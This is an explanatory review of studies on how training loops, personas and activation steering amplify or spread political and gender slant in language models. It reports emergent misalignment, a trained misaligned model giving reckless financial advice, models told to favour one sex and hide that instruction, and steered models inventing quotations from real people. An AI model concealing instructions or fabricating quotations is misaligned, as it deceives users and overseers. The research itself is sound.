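Training that changes a model's behaviour on one topic can also change it on others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that fine-tuning a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in areas the examples do not cover. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that a belief can pass from one model to another through training text that never mentions it. Removing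 every political passage from machine-written training text might therefore fail to remove a political slant.

Amplifying a slant is different from spreading it to other topics. Suppose a city's transport office fine-tunes its chatbot on examples about a road charge, 80% of them favourable. If the chatbot then supports the charge 80% of the time, it has matched the examples. If its support for higher parking fees also rises from 50% to 70%, the slant has spread to a topic the examples didn't cover, which is a side effect. If it instead supports the charge 95% of the time while its answers on parking stay the same, it has amplified the slant without spreading it.

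Emergent misalignment is evidence that a trained behaviour can spread beyond the topic it was trained on. To show that training also amplifies the behaviour, an experimenter would have to compare its strength in the model's answers on that topic with its strength in the training examples.

### GPT-2 trained on its own news

Much new text online now comes from language models, and later models may learn from it, so a small slant could grow with each generation. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 real articles about US politics, with 506 each from left-leaning, centre and right-leaning outlets. This produced generation 0. They then prompted the model with the titles and successive blocks of the real articles, and joined its continuations into 1,518 new articles. They trained generation 1 on these new articles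 and repeated the process up to generation 10.

A separate model, trained on news articles labelled by their outlet's leaning, classified the output. It classified 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 53.7% of generation 0's, although right-leaning articles made up one third of generation 0's fine-tuning text. With repeated training, the share rose to a peak of 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off.

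Part of this growth may come from deterministic decoding, which Wang and colleagues used to generate the text. It can turn a 60% lean in a model into a 100% lean in its output, and the next generation would then learn from the more one-sided text. Repeating the experiment at temperature 1 would show how much of the amplification comes from training itself.

The classifier may also have introduced error. It was accurate on real articles, but GPT-2's text became repetitive and largely incoherent by generation 10. If the classifier tended to label garbled text as right-leaning, worsening text would look like a growing slant. Two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The right-leaning share levelled off after generation 6 while text quality kept falling, and the slant also appeared in the wording of an article that the team followed closely. The original described the electoral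 dilemmas behind Donald Trump's immigration policy, but by generation 4 the article mostly praised his character and called him "a man of action".

The team tried three remedies. Training for five times as long, with less protection against overfitting, slowed the growth in right-leaning output at first but not later, and made the text worse. Adding 10% of the real articles back in each round worked much better, leaving 41.9% of the output right-leaning at generation 10. Keeping all the earlier training text gave 42.7%. Both figures are lower than generation 0's, but still about 9 percentage points higher than the share in the balanced articles.

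In a second experiment, all 1,518 starting articles came from centre outlets, as did the real articles added in each round. The centre share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. Wang and colleagues count this as bias amplification, which it is relative to generation 0. Relative to the original training text, which was 100% centre, the centre share was 27 points too low at the start and 12 points too low at the end. The added articles would be expected to raise the centre share.

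### Stereotypes in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (August 2026) ran a similar loop in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, with a control group trained only on human text. They used the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 27,752 short biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They first trained the model on the human biographies, then had it write new ones by either continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or following three real examples. Next, they trained it on its own biographies for five rounds. Depending on the run, each round started either from the previous round's model or from the same earlier model.

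To measure stereotyping, the team gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession c, they calculated

gap(c) = accuracy on men's biographies − accuracy on women's biographies.

They squared the 28 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, so that gaps in opposite directions would not cancel out. The table shows the results in percentage points.

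| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued openings, same model throughout | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Written from examples, same model throughout | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, restarted each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
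| Written from examples, restarted each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap was larger than at the start in every round with machine-written text, but it shrank slightly with human text. This is good evidence that the machine-written biographies widened the gap. The evidence that the effect builds up from round to round is weaker, because in the third and fourth rows the gap ended close to or below its level after round 1. In some rows the gap also changed by around four points between neighbouring rounds, so a single run of each kind is not enough to establish a trend.

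Attorneys and nurses accounted for most of the largest increase. In the second row of the table, the gap between how well the model recognised men and women rose from 20.5 to 49.0 points for attorneys, favouring men, and from 8.8 to 42.8 points for nurses, favouring women. Without these two professions, the overall gap would have risen from 13.0 to only 15.6 points.

Other measures gave mixed results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two nearly identical sentences. This rate began at 57.8% and ended higher in two of the four kinds of run and lower in the other two. The SoFA score, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gender it mentions, doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 in the second row's run. The gap between the probabilities the model assigned to men's and women's biographies also grew, but it grew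 almost as much with human text, so machine-written text was not the main cause.

Proskurina and colleagues sampled the biographies at a temperature of 0.9, which makes the most likely words slightly more likely. If that temperature applied to whole answers and each new model copied the result perfectly, a 60% lean would reach 61% after one round and 67% after five. Sampling could therefore amplify a lean slightly even if training added no bias of its own.

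### Slant and loss of quality

Repeated training on generated text can also cause model collapse, in which a model stops producing rare kinds of text and its output gets worse. This is different from a growing slant, because a model can lose variety without favouring one side. For example, a model that wrote only two essays, one for the road charge and one against it, each half the time, would have lost nearly all its variety but would not lean either way.

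In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) found that a model trained on its own output gave less varied answers, though they were still correct. The experiment used logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check. Adding fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it.

Perplexity, a common measure of text quality, can miss both problems. GPT-2's perplexity improved over the generations even as the articles stopped making sense, because repetitive text is easy to predict. In the biography experiment, perplexity on the training text improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the run with the largest gap.

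Proskurina and colleagues conclude that stereotyping grows before a model's general ability declines. The first round supports this, as the stereotyping gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.6. The two effects are harder to separate in later rounds. MMLU scores fell from 42.1% to 32.1% in the run with the largest gap, but they also fell to 34.6% with human text alone, so most of that loss came from the repeated training rather than the machine-written text.

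Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 for separate causes of the changes in slant and text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with slant and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. Wang and colleagues take the overlap of 389 neurons as a sign of different mechanisms. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the result suggests that the groups are largely unrelated. But it rests on correlations, which cannot show that any of these neurons caused either change.

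### Loops that do not amplify

Roe and colleagues tested many more loops and found that amplification was rare. They trained Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, a low opinion of human nature and misalignment. In one test, a misaligned model advised a user to put a whole work bonus into a single technology start-up. They then trained each new model from the original one, using only its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. The team counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

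Only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on free-form documents showed amplification. When the models trained on replies to users, traits mostly stayed the same or faded. With enough examples, one trait held steady for 20 cycles. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random choices never reproduced the growth, although growth in sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats. When traits did grow, the text usually deteriorated, and some of the most optimistic replies were almost entirely lucky emojis.

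Chance could explain much of this pattern. If half of a model's replies show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 is typically off by about 9 percentage points. The next model learns from that sample, so the typical error grows to about 18 points over four cycles, which is more than the team's threshold. With samples of 1,000 replies, it would be about 3 points. This estimate is rough because the trait scores are not simple proportions, but it fits the finding that growth appeared with samples of 30 or 40 and disappeared with larger ones.

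Preference training was the exception, as it made traits grow under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The team used DPO to make each model prefer its predecessor's replies to the original model's, and continued training from the latest model each cycle. The text stayed fairly coherent, though its sentences became very short. These comparisons reward a model for moving further from the original every time, whereas copying gives it a fixed set of text to match. Restarting from the original model each cycle removed nearly all of the growth.

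These results don't necessarily contradict those from GPT-2. Roe and colleagues added traits that the original models lacked, so restarting from those models would tend to weaken the traits. By contrast, GPT-2 produced far more right-leaning than left-leaning text before any fine-tuning, and Qwen already had a gap of 10.3 points between men and women. According to Roe and colleagues, *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, repeated training amplifies a model's initial biases. This would explain why GPT-2's left-leaning share stayed small, but not why right-leaning articles increased relative to centre ones, which were slightly more common in the original model's output.

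The experiments also differ in model size, training text, sampling method and measure of slant, any of which could affect the results. Roe and colleagues used models of up to 70 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2 or the Qwen model in the biography study, but they did not test left–right slant. A direct test would use the same model and the same loop to compare a political lean the model already had with one added by fine-tuning.

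## Experiments that steer a finished model

People can also steer a model after training, by giving it instructions or by changing its activations as it generates text. If the request has an exact target, an experimenter can measure whether the output undershoots or overshoots it. Few experiments set such a target, and the clearest experiment that does concerns writing style rather than politics.

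### Splitting the error in two

To separate miscalibration from side effects, Chang and colleagues place three points in one space: the original text, the text the user wants and the text the model writes. Each axis of the space is a trait scaled from 0 to 1. The steering error is the distance between the wanted text and the model's text, which they split into a part along the request and a part at right angles to it:

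miscalibration = error along the request ÷ length of the request

side effects = error across the request ÷ distance the text actually moved.

Suppose the city's transport office has a leaflet that scores 0.2 for support of the road charge and 0.2 for formality. It asks a model for a version that scores 0.5 and 0.6, a requested change of length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The model's version scores 0.7 and 0.6, so the steering error is 0.2. In the requested direction, the scores moved (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4)/0.5 = 0.62, which is 0.12 too far, so miscalibration is 0.12/0.5 = 0.24. The error at right angles to the request is 0.16, since 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.2². The scores moved 0.64 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.16/0.64 = 0.25.

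The model matched the requested formality exactly, and its only error was expressing too much support for the charge. Most of that error counts as a side effect, even though the office had asked for both traits to change. So when a request covers several traits, the side-effect score includes error from changing them in the wrong proportions.

Chang and colleagues report miscalibration as an unsigned quantity and do not say how many outputs overshot, so their results show the size of the errors but not their direction.

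### A rewriting test with exact targets

Their main test paired each of 64 texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels, with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. The four traits were reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, all of which a program can calculate by formula. Each request changed three of them by between 0.1 and 0.7.

Larger models judged the size of a change better, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.718, which corresponds to moving at about 46 degrees to the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a random guess.

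Models had particular trouble separating traits that usually occur together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 when the two traits had to move in the same direction and 0.535 when they had to move in opposite directions.

Adding specific editing instructions to the prompt and removing a warning to change nothing else lowered the 8B model's miscalibration to 0.444, but side effects stayed high. Choosing the most accurate of four attempts gave the same model a steering error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031.

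Chang and colleagues also trained the 8B model with reinforcement learning. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request specified only one. The table gives average scores.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
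| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Most of the errors before training were probably undershoots. The untrained model returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which gives a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. Its rewrites also shared most of their wording with the originals.

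Training on the whole error reduced miscalibration by 70% but slightly increased side effects. Rewarding only accuracy in the requested direction more than doubled side effects and reduced miscalibration less. A developer who rewarded a model only for reaching the right amount of slant might see the same pattern.

Before training, the side-effect score was 0.114 higher for requests that moved the two traits in opposite directions than for requests that moved them together. Training reduced the gap to 0.005, but nearly all of the reduction came from the second, easier kind of request getting worse, from 0.216 to 0.322. The harder requests improved only from 0.330 to 0.317, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the model learned to control the traits separately.

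A model can reach its target while making the text worse in another way, as one rewrite shows. Asked to make a news story less formal, the trained model changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The formality formula counts parts of speech, so adding adverbs and interjections lowered the score as intended. The extra words also lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6.

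### Political personas

The usual way to steer a finished model's politics is to give it a persona, a description of a character to adopt. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wrote moderate, strong and radical versions of personas for the economic left, the economic right, social libertarians and social authoritarians. Each persona was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt. A company could also put a persona generated from a user's history there.

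The models rated 70 political statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They answered the full set ten times under each of the twelve personas and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers. The team converted these into scores from 0 to 100 on four scales: economic policy, tradition versus progress, authority versus liberty, and national versus international outlook.

The persona accounted for 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% of the variance on the tradition–progress scale. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7% respectively, and differences in how models reacted to the same persona accounted for a further 8% and 5%.

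These shares depend heavily on the design. Bućan and colleagues chose personas from across the political spectrum, and twelve similar personas would have explained much less of the variance. They also cite an audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire, in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance. Their own result is good evidence that a paragraph of instructions can move a model much further than models usually differ from one another. The average movement ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2 on the economic and tradition–progress scales combined. An equally long persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by only 3.9 points, compared with 37.8 for the radical ones, so length was not the cause.

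Personas also made the models choose the neutral option less often. Without a persona, they chose it 37.9% of the time, with rates ranging from 6.4% for Gemini to 81.6% for Qwen. They chose it 1.9% of the time under the radical left persona and less than 1% of the time under the radical libertarian and authoritarian personas. Part of the measured movement is therefore a change from giving no opinion to giving one.

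### When a stronger instruction has less effect

More extreme personas did not always produce more extreme answers. On the economic scale, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers under the radical left persona than under the strong left one. On the economic and tradition–progress scales combined, three of the seven moved less far from their starting point under the radical persona than under the strong one.

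Bućan and colleagues say that radical prompting "overshoots", but no model passed a target. The result is saturation, meaning that a stronger push moves the models little further or even partly back. Safety training may keep the models from taking extreme positions. They may also have had little room left on the scale, because under the radical left persona they were on average within 8 points of its left end. The wording of the statements could also contribute, because a persona that regards all wealth as theft might reject a modest reform that a less radical socialist would support, and the questionnaire would score this as a move to the right.

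Bućan and colleagues do not identify the cause of the retreat, but they argue that a model that simply mirrored its instructions would give stronger answers to stronger prompts. This argument is weak if the questionnaire's limits caused the retreat. Whether following a persona counts as sycophancy is also disputed.

The study cannot show whether the moderate personas produced moderate answers. Only the radical personas had a target, the end of the scale, which no score can pass. If the moderate left persona had produced the answers of a committed socialist, the test would have recorded a large shift but no error. Detecting this overshoot would require a target score for each moderate persona, such as the average score of real people who fit the description.

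The models' answers suggest that they interpret moderate personas differently from one another, and so cannot all be matching the same target. Bućan and colleagues measured how each persona changed each model's answer to every statement, then correlated these changes between models. The average correlation was 0.66 to 0.81 for the radical personas but only 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate ones. However, small changes are also noisier, which lowers the correlation.

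### Distance travelled and distance remaining

The models moved an average of 52 points under the radical right persona and 38 under the radical left one, because most of them started on the left. They still finished slightly farther from the right end of the economic scale (11.5 points) than from the left end (7.9 points). On a scale where 100 is the far left, a model that starts at 70 has to move 22 points to reach 92 but 59 points to reach 11. A study that reports only the distance moved will therefore make a left-leaning model look unusually easy to push right.

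Bućan and colleagues conclude that the models' starting positions explain the asymmetry. That holds for economics, but starting positions explain only part of the asymmetry between authority and liberty. On that scale, where 100 is complete liberty, the models started at about 56. The radical authoritarian persona moved them to about 6, and the radical libertarian one to about 85. The models therefore moved 89% of the available distance towards authority but only 67% of the distance towards liberty.

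### Opinions the persona never mentions

In a follow-up test, each persona combined an economic position with a position on authority but did not mention tradition or progress. Depending on the model, scores on the tradition-progress scale still differed by 32 to 62 points across the four personas, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic scale. The right-wing authoritarian persona moved every model into the traditional half of the scale, while the other three left every model in the progressive half.

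The models linked authoritarian right-wing politics with social tradition, just as they had linked difficult writing with formality. Six of the seven came 2.7 to 11.4 points closer to the targets for common combinations (the libertarian left and the authoritarian right) than to those for the authoritarian left and the libertarian right. The questionnaire may partly explain this, since one statement can count towards several scales.

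Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini clearly fell short of the requested corners. Each model's four average positions enclosed only 13% to 15% of the possible area, compared with 31% to 39% for the other four models. A model that reached every corner would have enclosed the whole area.

### What a multiple-choice answer leaves out

A questionnaire can exaggerate the effect of a persona. Suppose a model would write the same three arguments for a road charge and two against it with or without a persona. It might summarise them as "neutral" without the persona and "agree" with it, so its score would change although its arguments had not. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a single label can turn hedged reasoning into a definite position. However, this requirement did not seem to hide many refusals. When they allowed DeepSeek to refuse, it refused in only 5 of 420 answers under radical personas.

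*The Neutral Mask* argues that questionnaires may also create some of the left lean that researchers find in models without personas. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responded to 84 openings such as "Abortion access in America should be". Its replies to political openings set out several perspectives without taking a side. The prompts included no persona, so the study does not show how much a persona would have changed the replies. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same personas and comparing their questionnaire answers with their essays.

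### Instructions to favour one sex

Steering can work better when it agrees with a pattern in the data. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had five models predict whether school students would pass a course. They used records of 395 students of mathematics and 649 students of Portuguese. Some prompts told the model to favour female students, or male students, in borderline cases and to keep the instruction secret. The effect of an instruction was

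fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate + rise in the other group's predicted failure rate,

both relative to a run without the instruction.

In mathematics, the instruction to favour female students had an average effect of 0.246, compared with 0.095 for the instruction to favour male students. In Portuguese, the instruction to favour male students worked better on all five models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the pass rates in the records, which they describe as higher for female students in mathematics and for male students in Portuguese.

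Two sets of records are too few to confirm the explanation. One could also expect the opposite, because a group that passes more often has fewer predicted failures for the model to overturn. The pattern also changed when a second model summarised the records before the first made its predictions. In that setup, Claude and DeepSeek responded more strongly in mathematics to the instruction to favour male students.

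Wu and colleagues also tested whether several models working together amplify a bias. In their largest system, one model explained the data, one made predictions, and one settled disagreements with a conventional statistical predictor. When all three were told to favour female students in mathematics, the effect on Gemini 3 was 0.366, almost twice the 0.188 obtained by adding up the effects of instructing each model alone.

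They report similar patterns in other models, but in their figures for mathematics the combined effect exceeded the sum for only one other model, GPT-5.4 (0.103 against 0.070). It was smaller than the sum for Claude (0.090 against 0.184), DeepSeek (0.083 against 0.128) and Qwen (0.143 against 0.194). These results also cannot show overshoot, because "favour in borderline cases" does not specify how large the effect should be.

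### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering allows finer control over the strength of a push. In the form used by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, it replaces the activations h at one layer with

h + α n v.

Here v is the unit-length direction for the chosen trait, n adjusts the push to suit the layer, and α sets the strength of the push. An experimenter can raise α in equal steps, which is impossible with a persona. But setting α to 0.2 does not specify what share of answers should be favourable, so the experimenter needs a separate target to identify overshoot.

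Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 18 of 32, a random Republican tweet scored higher along this direction than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. While the model completed 150 political prompts, Tam then pushed its activations both ways along this direction, by 15% to 30% of their size.

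Many completions changed sides. When pushed left, the model wrote that "Medicare for All" would give every American comprehensive insurance. When pushed right, it wrote that the policy would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a Republican congressman. This happened at the lowest strength tested. Invented quotations attributed to real people appeared repeatedly, usually from people on the side the push favoured. This side effect is serious because it adds false evidence as well as slant.

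The push also changed the model's answers to some questions that do not mention politics. Asked where to live, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on cars and home energy did not take on a partisan slant.

Steering along the direction did not reliably shift the slant as intended. On a prompt about adding judges to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced an attack on the idea, while the rightward push produced an argument that it would be constitutional. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text either, as one output called "Medicare for All" "a step back for patient care". Tam gives examples rather than measuring slant or fluency at each strength, so the results do not show how fast either changed.

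*The Neutral Mask* reports that the same model's text stayed balanced when Tam steered it more narrowly, along individual features such as one associated with attacks on President Biden. The same steering produced partisan text in the version that had only been pretrained.

Tam concludes that preference training cut the link between these features and the output. However, pushing along a single policy feature moved the model's internal partisan score only about an eighth as far as pushing equally hard along the full partisan direction. The finished model may need a stronger push, which would also explain why it changed sides in the other experiment. The prompts may also have differed, since the model continued the sentence in that experiment but replied like a chatbot in this one.

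In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used activation steering to shift models' answers to the Political Compass in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured side effects much more systematically, though none of their seven groups of behaviours was about politics. They tested 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found working directions for 47 to 52 of them, depending on the model. For each direction, they generated text at five strengths, had another language model score every behaviour from 1 to 4, and fitted a straight line to the scores. They used only strengths at which the text did not obviously break down.

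For each direction, 33% to 50% of the possible side effects (about 22 to 33) were statistically significant. The typical significant effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, and the largest changed it by more than a point. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. The side effects grew almost linearly with strength within this range, so they begin well before the text breaks down.

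Most attempts to steer the model made it either more elaborate or more terse, and this single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. A developer steering for slant could easily change the length and detail of replies too, and should measure these separately from slant.

The similarity between two steering directions predicts these effects poorly. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that had significant effects on each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A similarity score is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict opposite effects, and the best such score explained only 23% of the variation.

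Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast from text the model wrote without steering. They trained one formula, W, to predict how a change at the steered layer would appear at a later layer, and another, r, to recognise each behaviour there. The predicted effect of a push v is the dot product of Wv and r, which is positive if the push should strengthen the behaviour. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting the size of an effect, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changed under any push. A developer can use the forecast to help decide what to test, but still needs to run the tests.

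### The cost of a stronger push

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the question and how fluent it was. Other tests covered knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. As steering grew stronger, the concept generally became clearer and the average loss across eleven side-effect measures increased.

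To choose one strength for each method, they maximised the average of

3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

counting a reply as zero if any of its three scores was zero. A reply that scores 2 for concept and relevance but 1 for fluency gets 1.5, while an incoherent one gets nothing however clearly it expresses the concept. This rule avoids strengths that ruin the text, but losses were still large for some methods. The table shows changes from the unsteered 2-billion-parameter model on the 0-to-2 scales. The last column is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

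| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions (Prompt Steering) | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Learned directions with a strength that varies by token (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| One learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
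| Difference between average activations (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The simplest activation method lost almost as much fluency as it gained in the intended trait. A-PSR expressed the concept more clearly than written instructions did, but it lost more than four times as much relevance. On both models, any activation method that produced more of the concept than written instructions also had greater side effects overall. However, weak steering slightly improved scores on other tests in some cases.

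Steering that works in one language may do more damage in another. Yang and colleagues compared 13 steering methods in English and other languages. Outside English, 9 of the methods reduced fluency more, and 11 reduced relevance more. DiffMean strengthened the concept almost as much in the other languages as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled.

The highest concept score means only "clear expression", so the score cannot detect overshoot directly. A reply to a question about bus times could score 2 whether it mentions the road charge once or discusses nothing else. Only the relevance score would separate these two replies, so the drops in relevance in the table are the best sign here that steering went too far.

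## Simulated people compared with real people

A persona experiment with no human comparison shows how much a model's answers changed, but not whether they resemble the answers of the people it was imitating. To check this, an experimenter collects real people's answers to a set of questions, has a model answer the same questions while imitating those people, and compares the two sets of answers.

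### Replies written for users of X

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 real users of X who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. Six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, replied to the same posts the users had answered.

A classifier marked 50 of each user's earlier posts as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0). The average was the user's leaning score, and users between −0.25 and 0.25 counted as neutral. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the user only by this score. In the other, it gave the user's name, bio and 30 past posts instead.

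The past posts greatly changed the replies of DeepSeek V3, the larger DeepSeek model. The share of its replies on the Republican side rose from about 45% to 95% when it imitated Republicans, and the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% when it imitated neutral users.

These figures show exaggeration only if the real users were less one-sided, so Nudo and colleagues gave people and models the same consistency score:

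1 − average of |user's side − reply's side| ÷ 2.

For a partisan user, a reply scores 1 if it takes the user's side, 0.5 if it is neutral and 0 if it takes the other side. Four of the six models were less consistent than real Republicans when given only the leaning score. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models were more consistent than real users of either party when given the past posts. DeepSeek V3 therefore understated real Republicans' consistency when given only the score and exaggerated it when given the posts.

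The table, calculated from the study's counts of all replies, shows how the mix changed.

| Author of the replies | Neutral, score only | Neutral, past posts | Pro-Democratic, past posts | Pro-Republican, past posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 48% | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 (small) | 38% | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Mistral 123B | 57% | 13% | 61% | 26% |
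| Mistral 7B | 27% | 7% | 65% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 8% | 63% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V2 (small) | 44% | 13% | 60% | 27% |

Only two of the six models wrote more neutral replies than people did when given the score alone, and all six wrote fewer when given past posts. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash came closer to the human mix of replies with the posts than without them.

Nudo and colleagues conclude that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but the evidence is thin. The models overused partisan hashtags slightly more in Republican replies, yet all the extra partisan replies in the table are pro-Democratic. These totals do not refute the conclusion, because they do not separate replies by type of user and because a caricature depends on tone as well as on which side a reply takes.

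Including past posts in the prompt also made some models' replies more toxic. An automatic classifier rated about 5% of the real replies as toxic. The models wrote few toxic replies when given only the leaning score, but both Google models exceeded the human rate when given the posts. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply's toxicity among the 30 posts in its prompt. Faithful imitations would rank above the middle half the time, but replies from nearly all the models tended to rank higher.

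Exaggeration was easiest to see in the use of emojis and hashtags. About 13% of people's pro-Democratic replies contained an emoji and 4% contained a hashtag, compared with 51% for each in the larger Mistral model's replies. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek V3's pro-Democratic replies as in people's.

Part of the political gap may come from how it was measured. The classifier counted a message as neutral unless it explicitly supported a side. People often reply in a few words whose meaning depends on the post above, so the classifier may have missed more partisan replies from people than from models that wrote in slogans. The models also saw only posts about the election, which can make a user seem more preoccupied with politics than they are.

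### An earlier measure of caricature

*CoMPosT* introduced a way to measure caricature in 2023 that needs no human answers. It compares three sets of text from the same model: a persona discussing a topic, an unspecified "person" discussing that topic, and the persona with no topic. If a classifier cannot tell the first set from the second, the persona made no difference and there is no caricature. Otherwise, the score is

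(persona on topic − person on topic) ÷ (persona without topic − person on topic).

Each term in the score is the average similarity of a set of texts to a direction that runs from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. A score of 0 means that the simulated person discusses the topic as anyone would, and 1 means that the text reads as if the prompt had not mentioned the topic. For example, when GPT-4 answered as a nonbinary person on computers and electronics, it wrote about identity and activism. Its simulations were especially prone to caricature when they portrayed political groups or marginalised racial groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

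Because all three sets come from the model, the score measures distance from the model's generic answer. If real members of a group bring up their identity on some topic, an accurate simulation of them would score high.

### Extreme averages and narrow spreads

A simulated group can differ from a real one in its average opinion or in how much its members disagree. These errors are easy to confuse. Suppose five cyclists and five drivers rate a city's road charge from 0 to 10.

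| | Cyclists | Drivers | Gap between averages | Spread in each group | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Averages too extreme | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Spread too narrow | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.63 | 3.16 |

The spread is the standard deviation, and the last column is Cohen's d, a common measure of the difference between groups. Cohen's d more than doubles in both simulations, even though the narrow simulation has exactly the right averages, so a larger d does not show that a model pushed the groups apart.

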